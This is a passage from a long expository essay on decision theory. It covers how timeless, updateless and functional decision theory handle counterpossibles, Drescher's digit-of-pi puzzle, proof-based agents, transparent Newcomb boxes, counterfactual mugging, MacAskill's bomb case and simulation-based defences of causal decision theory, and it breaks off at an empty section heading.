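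Yudkowsky replied in a blog post, *Timeless Decision Theory and Meta-Circular Decision Theory* (2009), that this is why TDT relies on intervention. When the agent sets the node for its computation to "action 6", it cuts the node off from everything that would normally determine its output, including the comparison of values. The agent therefore can't infer that action 6 had the highest value. It still works out the consequences of the output, such as its own movement and the predictor's guess. Yudkowsky suggested that decisions may need this intervention in any case, because a formula that had to model its own output to produce it would never finish.

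The surgery separates learning that a choice was made from supposing that it was. If the agent lost its memory and a reliable witness told it that it had chosen action 6, it should conclude that it had calculated 6 to be best. Yudkowsky compares this to the assassination of John F. Kennedy. Someone who learns that Lee Harvey Oswald didn't shoot Kennedy should conclude that somebody else did, but if Oswald hadn't shot him, probably nobody would have. Yudkowsky and Soares give an example closer to the five-and-ten problem, in which an agent can pick up a $1 bill or a $100 bill. If we hear that she took the $1, we may guess that she had a good reason, perhaps that a strange man nearby was paying $1,000 for $1 bills. But if she had taken the $1 instead of the $100, she would just have been poorer.

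Wei Dai doubted that this required a causal diagram. His algorithm treats the world as a program that calls on the agent for an answer. To evaluate action 6, it replaces that call with "return action 6", runs the rest of the program and gets a value of 6. The same substitution gives $10 for taking the $10 bill. Dai was also willing to let the agent assume, only while predicting the result of action 6, that 6 was the best action, since a similar agent elsewhere would then choose 6 too.

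Yudkowsky agreed that an agent that could run the whole of reality apart from itself as a program might not need causal diagrams, but he doubted whether an agent can be separated from reality so neatly. The transistors in the agent's computer exert a tiny gravitational pull on everything around them, and their states depend on a calculation the agent hasn't finished. Substitution also works only where someone can find the calls to the agent's procedure and replace them. This is easy with an exact copy of the agent, but a predictor that reaches the same answer by a shortcut contains no such call.

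Drescher accepted that TDT doesn't make the mistake about actions 6 and 7. He took the example to show, more generally, that any decision theory has to specify what stays fixed when the agent imagines choosing differently. Different specifications give different senses of "if", and he proposed calling TDT's sense "if-timelessly". For example, if-timelessly he cooperated with Yudkowsky in a prisoner's dilemma, Yudkowsky would cooperate too, because some shared piece of reasoning settles both moves. Drescher preferred this phrasing because he didn't want to identify himself with the shared reasoning, which gives his own winnings no more weight than Yudkowsky's.

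So intervention deals with whatever lies upstream of the agent's output. It assumes that somebody has already worked out what lies downstream.

### A digit of pi

Drescher argued against that assumption in *A problem with Timeless Decision Theory (TDT)* (2010). He had asked Yudkowsky what it means for one computation to depend on another. Yudkowsky answered that computation D depends on computation C if, given what we know so far, supposing various outputs for C lets us infer new facts about D's output.

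In Drescher's counterexample, both boxes are transparent. The predictor uses a perfect simulation of the player to determine whether she would take only the large box if she saw a million dollars in it. It also picks an enormous number i at random and computes whether the i-th digit of pi is zero. She knows i but can't do the calculation, so she thinks there is a 10% chance that the digit is zero. The predictor puts the million in the large box if exactly one of the two answers is yes.

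| She would take one box on seeing the million | The digit is zero | Large box |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | Full |
| No | Yes | Full |
| Yes | Yes | Empty |
| No | No | Empty |

She sees the million, so she must be in one of the first two rows. She can infer that the digit isn't zero if her computation outputs "one box", and that it is zero if her computation outputs "both". By Yudkowsky's definition, the digit of pi depends on her choice. If she has a side bet that pays a billion dollars when the digit is zero, then under TDT she should take both boxes to win the bet.

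This is absurd and would also be expensive. Assume that she takes both boxes whenever the large one is empty. If she would take one box on seeing the million, the box is full 90% of the time and she collects, on average, 0.9 × $1,000,000 + 0.1 × $1,000 = $900,100. If she would take both, the box is full 10% of the time and she collects 0.1 × $1,001,000 + 0.9 × $1,000 = $101,000. She would be giving up about $800,000 to try to control a digit of pi, but she can't control it, so her chance of winning the side bet is 10% either way.

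Yudkowsky agreed that this part of the theory was unfinished and suggested two ways of finishing it. One was to draw a complete diagram of mathematics, showing which mathematical facts make others true. People seem to have some sense of these dependencies. For years mathematicians held that the Taniyama conjecture, a then unproved claim about certain curves, implied Fermat's Last Theorem, and they took this implication much more seriously than the equally valid one from 2 = 1.

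He preferred the other approach, which treats what an agent learns by mathematical reasoning differently from what it learns by looking. The player knows about the link between her choice and the digit only because she saw money in a box. Her diagram should therefore have one arrow to the box from her computation and another from the digit. When she sets her output to "both", the contents of the box change and the digit stays the same.

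Drescher didn't think the distinction between learning something by mathematics and learning it by observation would hold. Someone who feeds a conjecture to a theorem-proving program and reads "true" on the screen could be said to have done either. If this counts as observation, an agent will have to ignore a great deal of useful mathematics. If it counts as mathematics, the predictor could simulate the whole universe and tell the player, as a theorem, that its laws and starting conditions lead to a million dollars in the box. She could then learn what was in the box without looking.

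Yudkowsky then proposed that once the agent's computation has had a physical effect, the diagram should treat that effect as an ordinary event on which later events depend. Under this rule, one thing can control another only if the agent can discover the link between them without anyone having already run the computation. Otherwise, he remarked, simple logical combinations like the one in Drescher's example would tie an agent's decision to the price of fish.

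He admitted that the rule looked a bit ad hoc, but it handles another case too. A reliable informant tells a player that she and Agent X will make the same move in a prisoner's dilemma. If the informant found this out by running them both, Agent X might be a piece of paper with "Defect" written on it, and she would only lose by cooperating with it. If she compares the two programs and sees that their outputs must match, before she knows what the outputs are, then she has a reason to cooperate. A commenter objected that it shouldn't matter how the informant knows. If the moves are sure to match, she can only end up with mutual cooperation or mutual defection, and she prefers cooperation. But this is EDT's argument, and anyone who accepts it here will find it hard to reject in the chewing gum problem, where it implies that she should stop chewing gum.

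In the comments under *A problem with Timeless Decision Theory (TDT)*, Yudkowsky also conceded that the player's output is just as constant as the digit of pi, even though her choice intuitively seems open and the digit doesn't. A model that changes either one is equally inconsistent, so logic gives no reason to vary her output and hold the digit fixed. This concession applies beyond this puzzle. The reason has to come from elsewhere, and his rule is an attempt to find it in how the agent got her information.

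### An agent that defies its own proofs

In *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, Soares and Fallenstein (2014) compare a version of updateless decision theory (UDT) that uses a diagram with one that uses proofs instead. Their doubts about the diagram are much like Drescher's. Nobody has a general rule for how a change in one algorithm's output should affect the outputs of others. For example, an opponent in a prisoner's dilemma might copy the agent's move 80% of the time and do the opposite otherwise. A person can draw the right diagram for this, with one arrow from the agent's algorithm and another from a source of chance, but finding such a diagram automatically is harder than spotting exact copies.

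The proof-based version lists the possible outcomes from best to worst. Starting with the best outcome, it checks each action in turn for a proof that taking this action leads to that outcome. If there is one, it takes the action. If there is no such proof for any action, it moves on to the next outcome. If it reaches the end of the list without finding a proof, it takes the action that comes first alphabetically.

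In a prisoner's dilemma against an identical program, again with a payoff of 2 for mutual cooperation and 3 for defecting alone, the agent first looks for a proof that some action gets it 3. No such proof exists, because its opponent will do whatever it does. It then finds a proof that cooperating gets it 2, so it cooperates. Nobody has to tell the agent where its copy is or draw arrows in a causal diagram, because the proof shows how the two programs' actions are connected. The copy can be written in another programming language, provided there is still a proof that the two programs agree.

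This agent uses the same kind of "if" that led the earlier program to take $5, but when it faces the two bills, it takes the $10. Suppose it considers the $5 bill first. It looks for a proof that taking $5 leads to getting $10. Since taking $5 actually leads to getting $5, such a proof could exist only if there were also a proof that the agent doesn't take $5. But on finding the first proof, the agent would take $5, and Peano arithmetic would have proved something false. So there is no proof that taking $5 leads to getting $10. The agent then considers the $10 bill, finds the obvious proof that taking it leads to getting $10, and takes it.

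Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, then a researcher at the same institute, gave the general argument in 2014. If there were a proof that the agent won't take some action, then by explosion that action would imply the best outcome on the list. The agent would then have to take it, contradicting the proof, or take another action that also implies the best outcome. So either the agent actually gets the best outcome, or no proof rules out any of its actions and every proof it finds describes a real consequence. The earlier program acted in line with the proof that it wouldn't take $10, whereas this agent would act against any such proof, so no such proof exists.

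This is the most successful of the repairs, and it fits Yudkowsky's original idea well. The agent considers only options that it can't rule out, and its design guarantees that it can't rule them out too early. But the guarantee covers only an agent examining itself. Soares and Fallenstein ask what happens when the same method assesses a different program, one that always outputs "Low". The available actions are High, Med and Low, worth 3, 2 and 1. It is easy to prove that the program doesn't output "Med", so "if it outputs Med, the result is 3" is true by explosion. If the method considers Med before High, it will identify Med as the program's best action. Perhaps the question was a bad one. They wonder whether a rock with "Low" written on it is an agent, and what it would mean for the rock to have chosen High.

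The method also requires the agent to prove that an action leads to a particular payoff. It can't do this for any action against the opponent that copies its move 80% of the time, so it chooses the action that comes first alphabetically. It therefore cooperates, as a follower of TDT would at those odds, but only because "cooperate" comes before "defect". A similar problem arises when the other agents are looking for proofs about what this one will do, since Peano arithmetic may be too weak to settle what any of them does.

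The results can be unwelcome even when every proof is available. In a game that Soares and Fallenstein take from Vladimir Slepnev, a person and an agent each write down a whole number from 0 to 10. If the numbers add up to 10 or less, each player receives the number of dollars they wrote. Otherwise, neither gets anything. The person doesn't understand the agent but has heard that it is a very good predictor, so he writes 9. The agent foresees this and writes 1, so it earns less money because it can predict him.

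### Probabilities instead of proofs

Most decisions involve uncertain outcomes, so an agent would rather ask how much money to expect, given that its computation outputs a particular action. The usual formula, like EDT's, divides by the probability of that output. If the agent knows that its computation won't give that output, the probability is zero and the formula is undefined.

Making the agent slightly unsure of what it will do removes the zero probability but doesn't solve the problem. Soares and Fallenstein imagine an agent that is almost certain to take a poor action and would take the best one only if cosmic rays had damaged its circuits. Given that it takes the best action, it should expect to need repairs and would give up a lot to have itself reset, so the best action looks worse than it is. The agent has confused the consequences of an act with the likely explanations for it,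 as in the example of the strange man buying $1 bills.

*Logical induction*, which Scott Garrabrant and colleagues published in 2016, supplies the missing theory of uncertainty about mathematics. It treats probabilities as prices in a market where efficient programs buy and sell bets on mathematical statements. A bet pays out once someone proves the statement. The method sets prices so that none of these programs can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount, so the prices reflect patterns in mathematics long before there are proofs. An agent can use them to assign a probability to 678 × 987 being 669186, or to its own computation outputting "take both", before the calculation finishes.

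The agent can now divide by a probability above zero, but the result may not be accurate for actions it never takes. If the agent doesn't take the $10 bill, bets on what would happen if it did lapse, so traders lose nothing by being wrong. An agent that believes the $10 bill is worthless can therefore go on believing it forever.

An obvious remedy is to make the agent experiment. Suppose a random device overrides its choice 1% of the time. It soon learns that the $10 bill is worth $10, which disposes of the five-and-ten problem. In Newcomb's problem, however, the remedy can teach the wrong lesson. Imagine that Andy plays many times and normally takes one box, and that he and his copy have separate devices. When his own device makes him take both, the copy has usually taken one box as normal, so the closed box is full 99% of the time. The averages are:

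One box: 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000

Both boxes: 0.99 × $1,001,000 + 0.01 × $1,000 = $991,000

Taking both looks $1,000 better, so he switches. His copy learns from the same figures and switches too, and from then on he averages about $11,000 a round. If the two devices always fired together, he would find the closed box empty every time he experimented with taking both, and he would go on taking one box. He learns from the experiments what happens when a device interferes with his computation, which depends on how the devices are wired, but not what would happen if the computation had a different output.

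An agent can therefore use logical induction to estimate how likely a computation is to give a certain output, but not to work out what would be true if it did. This is probably why Demski could report only an "evidential conditional" from it.

### How much the theory's authors concede

Yudkowsky and Soares describe the lack of a satisfactory account of counterpossibles as the main drawback of functional decision theory (FDT) compared with CDT. They also considered having an agent ask what would happen if she used a different decision function, rather than if her own function had a different output. This seems possible to suppose, since people do change their methods, but the predictor in Newcomb's problem has studied the function she actually uses. To get the right answer, she would have to imagine the predictor treating her actual function as if it behaved like the other one, which again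 means imagining a function with an output that it doesn't have.

They call the difficulty "technical rather than philosophical", a more confident view than Soares held a few years earlier. After setting out the attempts with diagrams and proofs, Soares and Fallenstein asked which laws of logic fail when a deterministic algorithm outputs something other than its actual output, and how the failure affects other statements. They weren't sure that such questions meant anything, or that a satisfactory general method existed. The later confidence rests mostly on the observation that people notice when somebody is predicting them and think sensibly about how their choices bear on the prediction.

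Wolfgang Schwarz's case of a man deciding whether to have children is a problem for that confidence. If the man's father faced the same decision and followed FDT, then supposing that FDT advises against children means supposing that the man, who knows he exists, was never born. Someone who asks what his life would be like without children ordinarily assumes that he would still exist. So in this case, at least, FDT's supposition differs from the one people make.

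Yudkowsky and Soares compare hypotheticals to notes on scratch paper, which an agent uses to reach a decision and then throws away. They don't regard them as beliefs or as descriptions of other worlds. So they could reply that a note leaving the man out is no worse than one describing an impossible output, as long as it leads him to choose well. Schwarz says the intuition behind FDT is that a pattern of behaviour is rational if it is good for the agent. If that is what choosing well means, the right way to imagine other options is whichever way leads to the best results.

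In 2009, Drescher tried to turn this thought into a theory. In his "metacircular" proposal, an agent chooses which facts to hold fixed when it imagines its options. It picks the set that leads to the best outcome, then repeats the process until the choice stops changing. Yudkowsky objected in *Timeless Decision Theory and Meta-Circular Decision Theory* that the agent must already have a way to work out what each set of facts would lead to. If it starts with CDT, it ends up with the same date-dependent rule as a CDT agent that rewrites itself, and still takes both boxes if the predictor has already studied it. Drescher conceded that he had specified the proposal hastily and that it was too simple to be correct.

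Yudkowsky and Soares also argue that FDT doesn't need a theory of every counterpossible. An agent only has to answer questions such as how a particular predictor's guess would change if her decision function had a different output, not what would follow if 2 were equal to 1. They suggest that such questions may be easier, and for an exact copy they are. However, Drescher's player asks this kind of question about a predictor with a perfect simulation of her, and while answering it she comes to think she can choose a digit of pi.

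## What should the agent do when it can see what its model says it controls?

In most of the games so far, the player chooses without knowing what the closed box holds. Her diagram links its contents to her decision, and nothing she can see contradicts the link. Drescher's puzzle about the digit of pi used transparent boxes, and he also devised a simpler version without the digit. In that version, the predictor puts $1,000,000 in the large box only if it expects her to leave the $1,000 behind when she sees that both boxes are full, and it is right 99% of the time. If she can see that the million is there, should she still leave the $1,000?

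When the agent can see the million in the box, CDT and EDT both recommend taking both boxes. CDT does so because her choice can't make the million disappear, and EDT because her choice gives her no new evidence about what the box contains. Yudkowsky and Soares think she should leave the $1,000, as FDT recommends.

### A million in plain sight

Under FDT, her diagram has one node for what she does on seeing a full box and another for what she does on seeing an empty one. The prediction determines which box she sees, and therefore which node governs her action. Having seen the million, she sets the first node, but she keeps the probabilities she had before she looked. Let q be the probability that she would take both boxes if the large one were empty. The expected payoffs are:

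Leave the $1,000: 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × q × $1,000 = $990,000 + q × $10

Take both: 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × q × $1,000 = $10,010 + q × $990

Anyone facing an empty large box would take the $1,000, so q is 1. Leaving the $1,000 is then worth $990,010, and taking it is worth $11,000. When she imagines taking both boxes, she imagines that she would probably see an empty large box.

The paper's text says that she doesn't condition on what she sees, and its calculation includes cases in which the box is empty, but the formula printed just above the calculation conditions on a full box. If she followed that formula, she would take both boxes, because taking both would be worth $1,001,000 and leaving the $1,000 would be worth $1,000,000. Yudkowsky and Soares evidently intend her to follow the calculation.

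Yudkowsky and Soares defend the result by comparing it with a problem from the philosopher Derek Parfit. A driver finds a man dying in the desert and will take him to the city only if he is going to pay her $1,000 when they arrive. She can tell with 99% accuracy whether he is lying. Once he is safe, paying gains him nothing, so followers of CDT and EDT wouldn't pay, and the driver leaves them to die. The problem has the same structure as the transparent boxes, yet many people who would pay the driver would also take both boxes. Yudkowsky and Soares suspect that people answer differently because one story presents the money more vividly, or because they feel the man would be betraying someone who saved him. A critic could reply that this feeling of betrayal is a good reason to pay the driver but doesn't apply to the boxes, since nobody owes the predictor anything.

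They also point out that a follower of EDT would pay for a blindfold to avoid seeing into the large box, although information should never make a rational agent expect to do worse. Followers of both older theories would also bind themselves in advance to leaving the $1,000. Schwarz accepts that people who leave the $1,000 mostly end up with a million, while people who take both mostly end up with $1,000. He still thinks taking both is the rational choice, because it guarantees $1,000 more.

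TDT's recommendation is harder to determine. Under its rule, an agent first takes account of what she knows, then sets the node for her computation. If the first step fixes the contents of the box, she should take both boxes. But in Yudkowsky's answer to Drescher's puzzle about the digit of pi, the player imagines the contents changing with her output even though she can see the million, and on that reading she leaves the $1,000. This reading seems closer to Pearl's rule for interventions, in which setting a variable alters whatever depends on it.

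### Paying after a lost toss

In counterfactual mugging, the agent sees the result of a fair coin toss, which no decision could have influenced. She has lost, and a predictor asks her to pay $100. If she had won, it would have given her $10,000, but only if it expected her to pay after a loss. In Vladimir Nesov's *Counterfactual Mugging*, the predictor is called Omega, and it truthfully tells her that paying will have no other consequences.

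Before the coin toss, committing to pay is worth $4,950 on average to the agent. Once she has lost the toss, paying costs her $100 and gains her nothing, so agents who follow CDT or EDT refuse to pay.

TDT's rule also implies refusing, on either reading, because no arrow runs from the agent's computation to the coin. Yudkowsky seems to have been dissatisfied with this. The LessWrong Wiki's *Counterfactual mugging* calls TDT's answer "undefined" and reports his argument that an agent who faces the problem repeatedly should pay, to improve her chance of getting the $10,000 next time. A follower of CDT could accept that argument too. The wiki also lists his post "Timeless Decision Theory: Problems I Can't Solve".

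Yudkowsky and Soares don't include the problem among the dilemmas in their paper on FDT, but their method implies that the agent should pay. She sets the node for what she does when Omega asks, and leaves the coin at even odds.

Wei Dai explains in *Towards a New Decision Theory* that UDT pays, provided that the agent's output is closely enough linked to Omega's prediction. With these prizes, a weak link is enough. Let d be how much being a payer raises the probability that Omega predicts payment. Paying is the better policy when 0.5 × d × $10,000 exceeds 0.5 × $100, so d only has to be more than one percentage point.

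Refusing to pay looks worse in a symmetrical version of the problem. Omega asks for $100 whichever way the coin lands, then pays $10,000 if the agent would also have paid had it landed the other way. An agent who takes the other outcome into account gains $9,900 every time, while one who ignores it gets nothing. But this doesn't settle the original problem, in which an agent who loses the toss and pays is $100 poorer.

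### Updating and choosing a policy

An agent who updates on an observation discards the possibilities it rules out, rescales the probabilities of the rest, and picks the best act. She can instead choose a policy, which is a rule that assigns an act to every observation she might make. She chooses it using the probabilities she had before observing anything, then follows it whatever she sees. The two methods lead to different acts in the mugging because her act after losing affects what she would have received after winning.

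In Wei Dai's proposal, the agent is a program, S, that takes an input, X, and returns an output, Y. X contains all the agent's memories and sensory data. The agent also has a list of programs that might be the world, each with a weight. For each possible Y, it works out how all these programs would run if S returned Y on input X. It then returns the Y with the highest expected utility across the list.

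The agent never uses its input X to set a program's probability to zero. If a program never calls S with X and doesn't otherwise depend on what S would return for X, it runs the same whatever output Y the agent chooses, so the agent can ignore it. In the mugging, the branch in which the agent wins never gives S the input "you lost", but it contains a predictor that works out what S would return on that input, so the agent has to count that branch.

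Updating and UDT usually give the same answer. Wei Dai's example is an urn with five red and five white balls. Before each draw, the agent gives a probability that the next ball will be red, and a scoring rule rewards accurate probabilities. Suppose the first ball is red. An agent that updates notes that four of the remaining nine balls are red and answers 4/9. A UDT agent reasons that its answer to "one red ball so far" affects its score only in the orders of drawing that start with red. 4/9 is the best single answer across those orders, so it gives that answer too, without having discarded the orders that start with white.

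This also answers an objection in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*. MacAskill imagines someone who expected to prefer avocado sandwiches to hummus, but has since tasted both and prefers hummus. He argues that if she had to do whatever looked best before the tasting, she would have to choose avocado. Abram Demski replied that even before the tasting, the policy of choosing whichever sandwich she turned out to prefer was better than always choosing avocado.

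Wei Dai's first version, UDT1, chose only an output for the input it had received, not a policy covering every possible input. Suppose two copies of an agent see different numbers, 1 and 2, and win a prize if they press different buttons. A copy that considers only its own output has no reason to prefer either button, but a policy such as "left on 1, right on 2" wins every time. Wei Dai published a correction in February 2010, "Explicit Optimization of Global Strategy (Fixing a Bug in UDT1)". Yudkowsky and Soares say in footnotes that they prefer a version of FDT that chooses policies, though the formula in their main text chooses acts. They think the difference matters only when several agents are involved.

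They accept that a good policy can require a costly act. In one of their examples, a blackmailer can start a program that will publish a secret, at a cost to the agent of $1,000,000, unless she pays $1,000. The blackmailer starts it only if she predicts that the agent will pay. Suppose she wrongly predicts payment from 0.09% of those who would refuse. A policy of paying costs $1,000, and a policy of refusing costs 0.0009 × $1,000,000 = $900 on average. A follower of FDT therefore refuses, even with the letter in her hand and knowing that the blackmailer has made a mistake about her. She loses a million dollars when she could have lost a thousand. (The paper adds that she would pay if the error rate were 0.011%. This must be a slip, since the calculation puts the threshold at 0.1%.)

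### The bomb

In MacAskill's best-known objection, the agent's life is at stake instead of a million dollars. She faces two open boxes and must take one. The left box contains a bomb, and if she takes it she will burn slowly to death. The right box is empty, but taking it costs $100.

A predictor, now long dead, simulated the agent to find out whether she would take the left box or the right one. If it predicted Right, it put a bomb in the left box, and if it predicted Left, it put nothing there. Its error rate was one in a trillion trillion. It left a note explaining that it predicted Right and therefore put a bomb in Left. She is the last person in the universe, she has a happy life, and nobody will predict her actions again.

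CDT and EDT recommend paying $100 for the right box. According to MacAskill, FDT recommends taking the left box. On its reasoning, if the agent's algorithm output "Left", the simulation would have output "Left" too, so there would be no bomb and she would save $100.

As a policy, going left is cheap. Let D be the value in dollars that she puts on avoiding this death. The expected costs are:

Go right: $100

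Go left, even on seeing a bomb: D ÷ 10^24

Going left costs less on average unless D is more than $100 × 10^24 = $10^26. At its present size, the world economy would take roughly a trillion years to produce that much. If she values her life at $10 million, going left costs her $10^-17 on average.

This calculation assumes that the predictor worked out what she would do on seeing a bomb, which MacAskill doesn't specify. A commenter under his critique asked what the simulated agent saw. If it saw an empty left box, the best policy is to go left when the box is empty and right when it holds a bomb. The simulated agent goes left, so the predictor puts a bomb in the box only by mistake, in which case she goes right, pays $100 and lives. UDT recommends this policy, so there is no conflict in this version.

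If the simulation also saw a bomb, the agent can't tell whether she is the simulation or the real person. Someone who cares only about herself might reason that if she is the simulation, her choice doesn't matter to her because she will cease to exist as soon as she makes it. If she is real, going left will kill her, so she should go right. The commenter pointed out that UDT can't represent this kind of selfishness. It assigns utilities to whole histories of the world, which don't mark anyone as "me", so a UDT agent cares what happens to the real person even if she is the simulation. He thought this was a real limitation for humans, but not for an AI that nobody designed to be selfish in this way.

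A 2026 post, *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as commitment*, removes the ambiguity by stipulating that the predictor considered exactly this situation, with a bomb visible in the left box. FDT then clearly recommends taking the left box.

### This agent burns

MacAskill objects that the odds no longer matter to her, because they described her prospects before she looked and she now knows that the bomb is there. He proposes a principle, Guaranteed Payoffs, that an agent who is certain of her situation and of what each act would bring should choose the act that brings the most. Going left violates this principle. Even if nobody should ever be completely certain of anything, he thinks a similar principle would hold for people who are nearly certain.

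Demski compares the objection to a gambler complaining that he lost a bet with odds of a trillion trillion to one in his favour. Knowing how the dice fell doesn't make it a bad bet. He also thinks that anyone who states a decision problem should have in mind some process that puts agents into it, and should judge a theory by how its followers do across that whole process. Almost none of the agents who would go left ever see a bomb, while almost all of those who would go right have to pay $100.

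But the gambler has already lost, whereas she can still take the right box and live. Demski's comparison shows that going left was a good policy to have, but MacAskill denies only that she should carry it out.

Another commenter agreed with MacAskill about which box to take, but for a different reason. An agent who sees the bomb should think it more likely that she has been misinformed about the predictor than that a one-in-10^24 event has occurred. Such doubt also affects which policy she should choose before looking. Suppose she values her life at $10 million, and let e be the probability, before she looks, that the left box will contain a bomb whatever she would do. Going left then has an expected cost of e × $10,000,000, which is less than the $100 cost of going right only if e is below 1 in 100,000. Few people would trust a story about a dead predictor that much. So a real person facing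 the bomb should probably go right, whether we evaluate the act or the policy. The philosophical disagreement remains only for an agent who has almost no doubt about the set-up.

### Policies and acts

MacAskill thinks the two sides are judging different things. He suspects that CDT and EDT are theories of which acts are right, while FDT is a theory of which method of deciding an agent should have. Similarly, a chess player wins by checkmating the king but may play better by following rules of thumb about where to put the rooks. MacAskill would apply causal reasoning to both acts and methods. If others can tell what sort of person someone is, it can be right to become a person who cooperates in prisoner's dilemmas and still be right to defect in a particular one.

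The best method also depends on the world an agent lives in. In Schwarz's problem Newcomb's Revenge, a demon puts a million in the opaque box only for people who would take both boxes in the original Newcomb problem. People disposed to take one box do worse here, and Schwarz sees no reason to think this demon is any less likely to exist than the original predictor. Yudkowsky and Soares exclude such cases as unfair because the payoff depends on what the agent would do in some other problem, though they admit they can't yet define fairness precisely. The bomb problem still meets their informal test, since its outcome depends only on what the agent does in that problem.

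Demski understands MacAskill's distinction but refuses to treat the two questions separately. He thinks the best method should follow the best policy, and the best policy should produce the best acts. A CDT agent choosing a method for future problems would often choose FDT, whereas an FDT agent would keep FDT. This counts against CDT as a guide to designing agents or making commitments. It is a weaker argument for someone already looking at the bomb, because she isn't choosing a method for the future, and the problem stipulates that nobody will predict her again.

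A follower of FDT facing the bomb doesn't confuse her model with the physical world. She believes the bomb is there, expects to burn if she goes left, and doesn't think she can remove it. She imagines a world without the bomb in order to choose. MacAskill therefore can't accuse her of getting a fact wrong, though he can accuse her of giving no special weight to the fact that matters most, the bomb's presence.

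But the case does undermine one reason for using such a model. In the ordinary Newcomb's problem, Andy doesn't know which of the two worlds he compares is actual, and he will get what he imagines for whichever option he takes. An agent who sees the bomb knows that if she goes left, her choice won't match the prediction this time. She compares going right with a world she has already ruled out, and if she acts on the comparison, she won't get what she imagined. Her ignorance can no longer justify including that world. The only remaining justification is that she should carry out the policy that was best in advance, which is a claim about rational choice that neither the causal diagram nor the bomb can settle.

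The cases also differ in how often, and how badly, people suffer for following the policy. With transparent boxes, 99% of those who would leave the $1,000 see a million and take it home. In the mugging, half of those who would pay lose $100. In the bomb case, only one in 10^24 of those who would take the left box dies, but she knows when she chooses that she will die to save $100. People who would leave the $1,000 but refuse the left box may be responding to these differences. If so, they need a principle other than FDT's, because the policy of taking the left box has a much better average outcome.

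## Can a model keep physical time order and still link the agent to its predictor?

Followers of CDT reject the arrow from Andy's computation to his copy's choice because the computation has no date and causes nothing. They would have fewer objections if ordinary causes, each earlier than its effect, linked Andy's decision to the contents of the closed box. Several writers, including some committed to CDT, have tried to build such a link. Each attempt depends on assumptions about the world that the usual description of Newcomb's problem neither includes nor rules out.

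### The player who may be a simulation

Suppose the predictor works by simulating the player, and the simulation thinks and feels just as she does. Someone facing the two boxes then can't tell whether she is the real player or the simulation. If she is the simulation, the predictor hasn't filled the closed box yet and will put the million in it only if she takes only that box, so her choice is an ordinary cause of the million being there.

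The statistician Radford Neal gave this argument in *Puzzles of Anthropic Reasoning Resolved Using Full Non-indexical Conditioning* (2006), as did the computer scientist Scott Aaronson in *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine* (2013). Aaronson suggests that predicting your choice is a "you-complete" problem, meaning that anything that can reliably solve it must contain a simulation detailed enough to count as another copy of you.

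Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?*, work out what a follower of CDT should do if she thinks she is equally likely to be either. Taking one box gains $1,000,000 if she is the simulation and loses $1,000 if she is real, so its expected advantage is

0.5 × $1,000,000 − 0.5 × $1,000 = $499,500

With these prizes, taking one box is better as long as her probability of being the simulation is above 1 in 1,001.

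The argument involves no backward causation. In the discussion of *Simulation-aware causal decision theory*, a forum post by a mathematics student, the student set out the order of events, which is the same as in Andy's game. The argument only adds uncertainty about the time, which is not a problem for CDT. When Andy hears from the recording that the experimenters have already dealt with the box, he must allow that he may be the copy, in which case the recording is false. A commenter compared this to knowing from family stories that one is descended from somebody famous, but not whether one is a grandchild or a great-grandchild.

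The argument depends on what the player wants. As in the bomb problem, a player who cares only about herself gains nothing from her choice if she is the simulation. Taking one box therefore costs her an expected 0.5 × $1,000 = $500, so she should take both. To avoid this, Neal supposed that the simulation has sympathy for the real player, or that the player had always planned to give the money to charity. The student admitted that the theory might fail at this assumption, but he thought one would want to build an agent this way.

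With that assumption, an agent who follows CDT also pays in counterfactual mugging. Suppose Omega runs a simulation of her only when she wins the coin toss, and tells the simulation that she lost. An agent who hears that she lost may be the real agent, or she may be the simulation whose answer decides whether the real agent gets $10,000. At even odds, the expected value of paying is 0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100 = $4,950. Before the toss, committing to pay had the same expected value.

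### How likely is she to be the simulation?

A less accurate predictor makes the probability harder to assign. In an example from Cooper and colleagues, the predictor is right 75% of the time because it tosses a coin first. On heads, it decides at random whether to fill the closed box, and on tails it simulates the player and acts on what the simulation does. The player faces the boxes once on heads and twice on tails.

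Philosophers disagree about how likely she is to be the simulation in such cases. "Halfers" hold that she has learned nothing about the coin, so the probability of tails is still 1/2. They assign half of that to her being the simulation, which gives 1/4. "Thirders" give equal weight to each of the three positions she might be in, which gives 1/3. Taking one box is better by about $249,000 on the halfer view and about $333,000 on the thirder view.

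The counts can also lead to different choices. Let t be the probability that the predictor runs a simulation, so that its accuracy is 0.5 + t/2. For a thirder, the odds of being the simulation rather than the real player are t to 1, since there is always one real player. She should take one box when t × $1,000,000 is more than $1,000, which means an accuracy above 50.05%. EDT's formula gives the same threshold. A halfer's odds of being the simulation are lower, so her threshold is higher, at about 50.1%.

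The thirder's match with EDT is not a fluke of these prizes. Where all the links run through exact copies, an earlier theorem guarantees that a policy that is best in advance is also one that CDT accepts, provided the agent counts as thirders do. Cooper and colleagues ask how far they can extend this to worlds where nobody runs a simulation. In one of their examples, Dorothea plays a prisoner's dilemma against her twin Theodora, who must decide twice with no memory of the first time. If Dorothea cooperates with probability p, she expects Theodora to cooperate each time with probability

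1/6 + 2p² − (4/3)p³

This matches what Dorothea would expect if Theodora ran three simulations of her before each decision, noted what most of them did, and did the same five times in six. Dorothea can therefore reason as if she had a 6 in 7 chance of being one of six simulations.

But Theodora isn't running any simulations. Cooper and colleagues suggest that Dorothea may have reason to identify with them anyway, because whether an agent should regard something as herself may depend only on how it behaves. A causal decision theorist who rejects TDT's arrows has little reason to accept this. The method also requires the other party's behaviour to change smoothly with the agent's policy. In some cases where that behaviour jumps suddenly, no reasonable way of assigning the probabilities makes CDT agree with the best policy.

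Neal (2026) argues in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two* that CDT is right in every case, but that its advice should change with the method of prediction. A predictor that used facts such as a player's age and school grades could be accurate enough for EDT to recommend one box, but it would not simulate anyone, so the player should take both. Near-perfect prediction would require simulating her thoughts, and in that case she should take one. If the simulations are unreliable and the predictor runs several, she may do best to choose at random. Neal thinks she should defect in a prisoner's dilemma.

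His argument assumes functionalism, the view that anything organised in the right way is conscious, whatever it is made of. Someone who agrees with Searle that running a program isn't enough for a mind could conclude from her own consciousness that she must be the real player, and so take both boxes.

Even where the simulation argument works, the agent influences either the prediction or her own takings, but never both, as Cooper and colleagues point out. This differs from TDT, under which she determines both at once. So if Andy noticed a sure sign that he was the original, the simulation argument would give him no reason to take one box.

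### Deciding before the prediction

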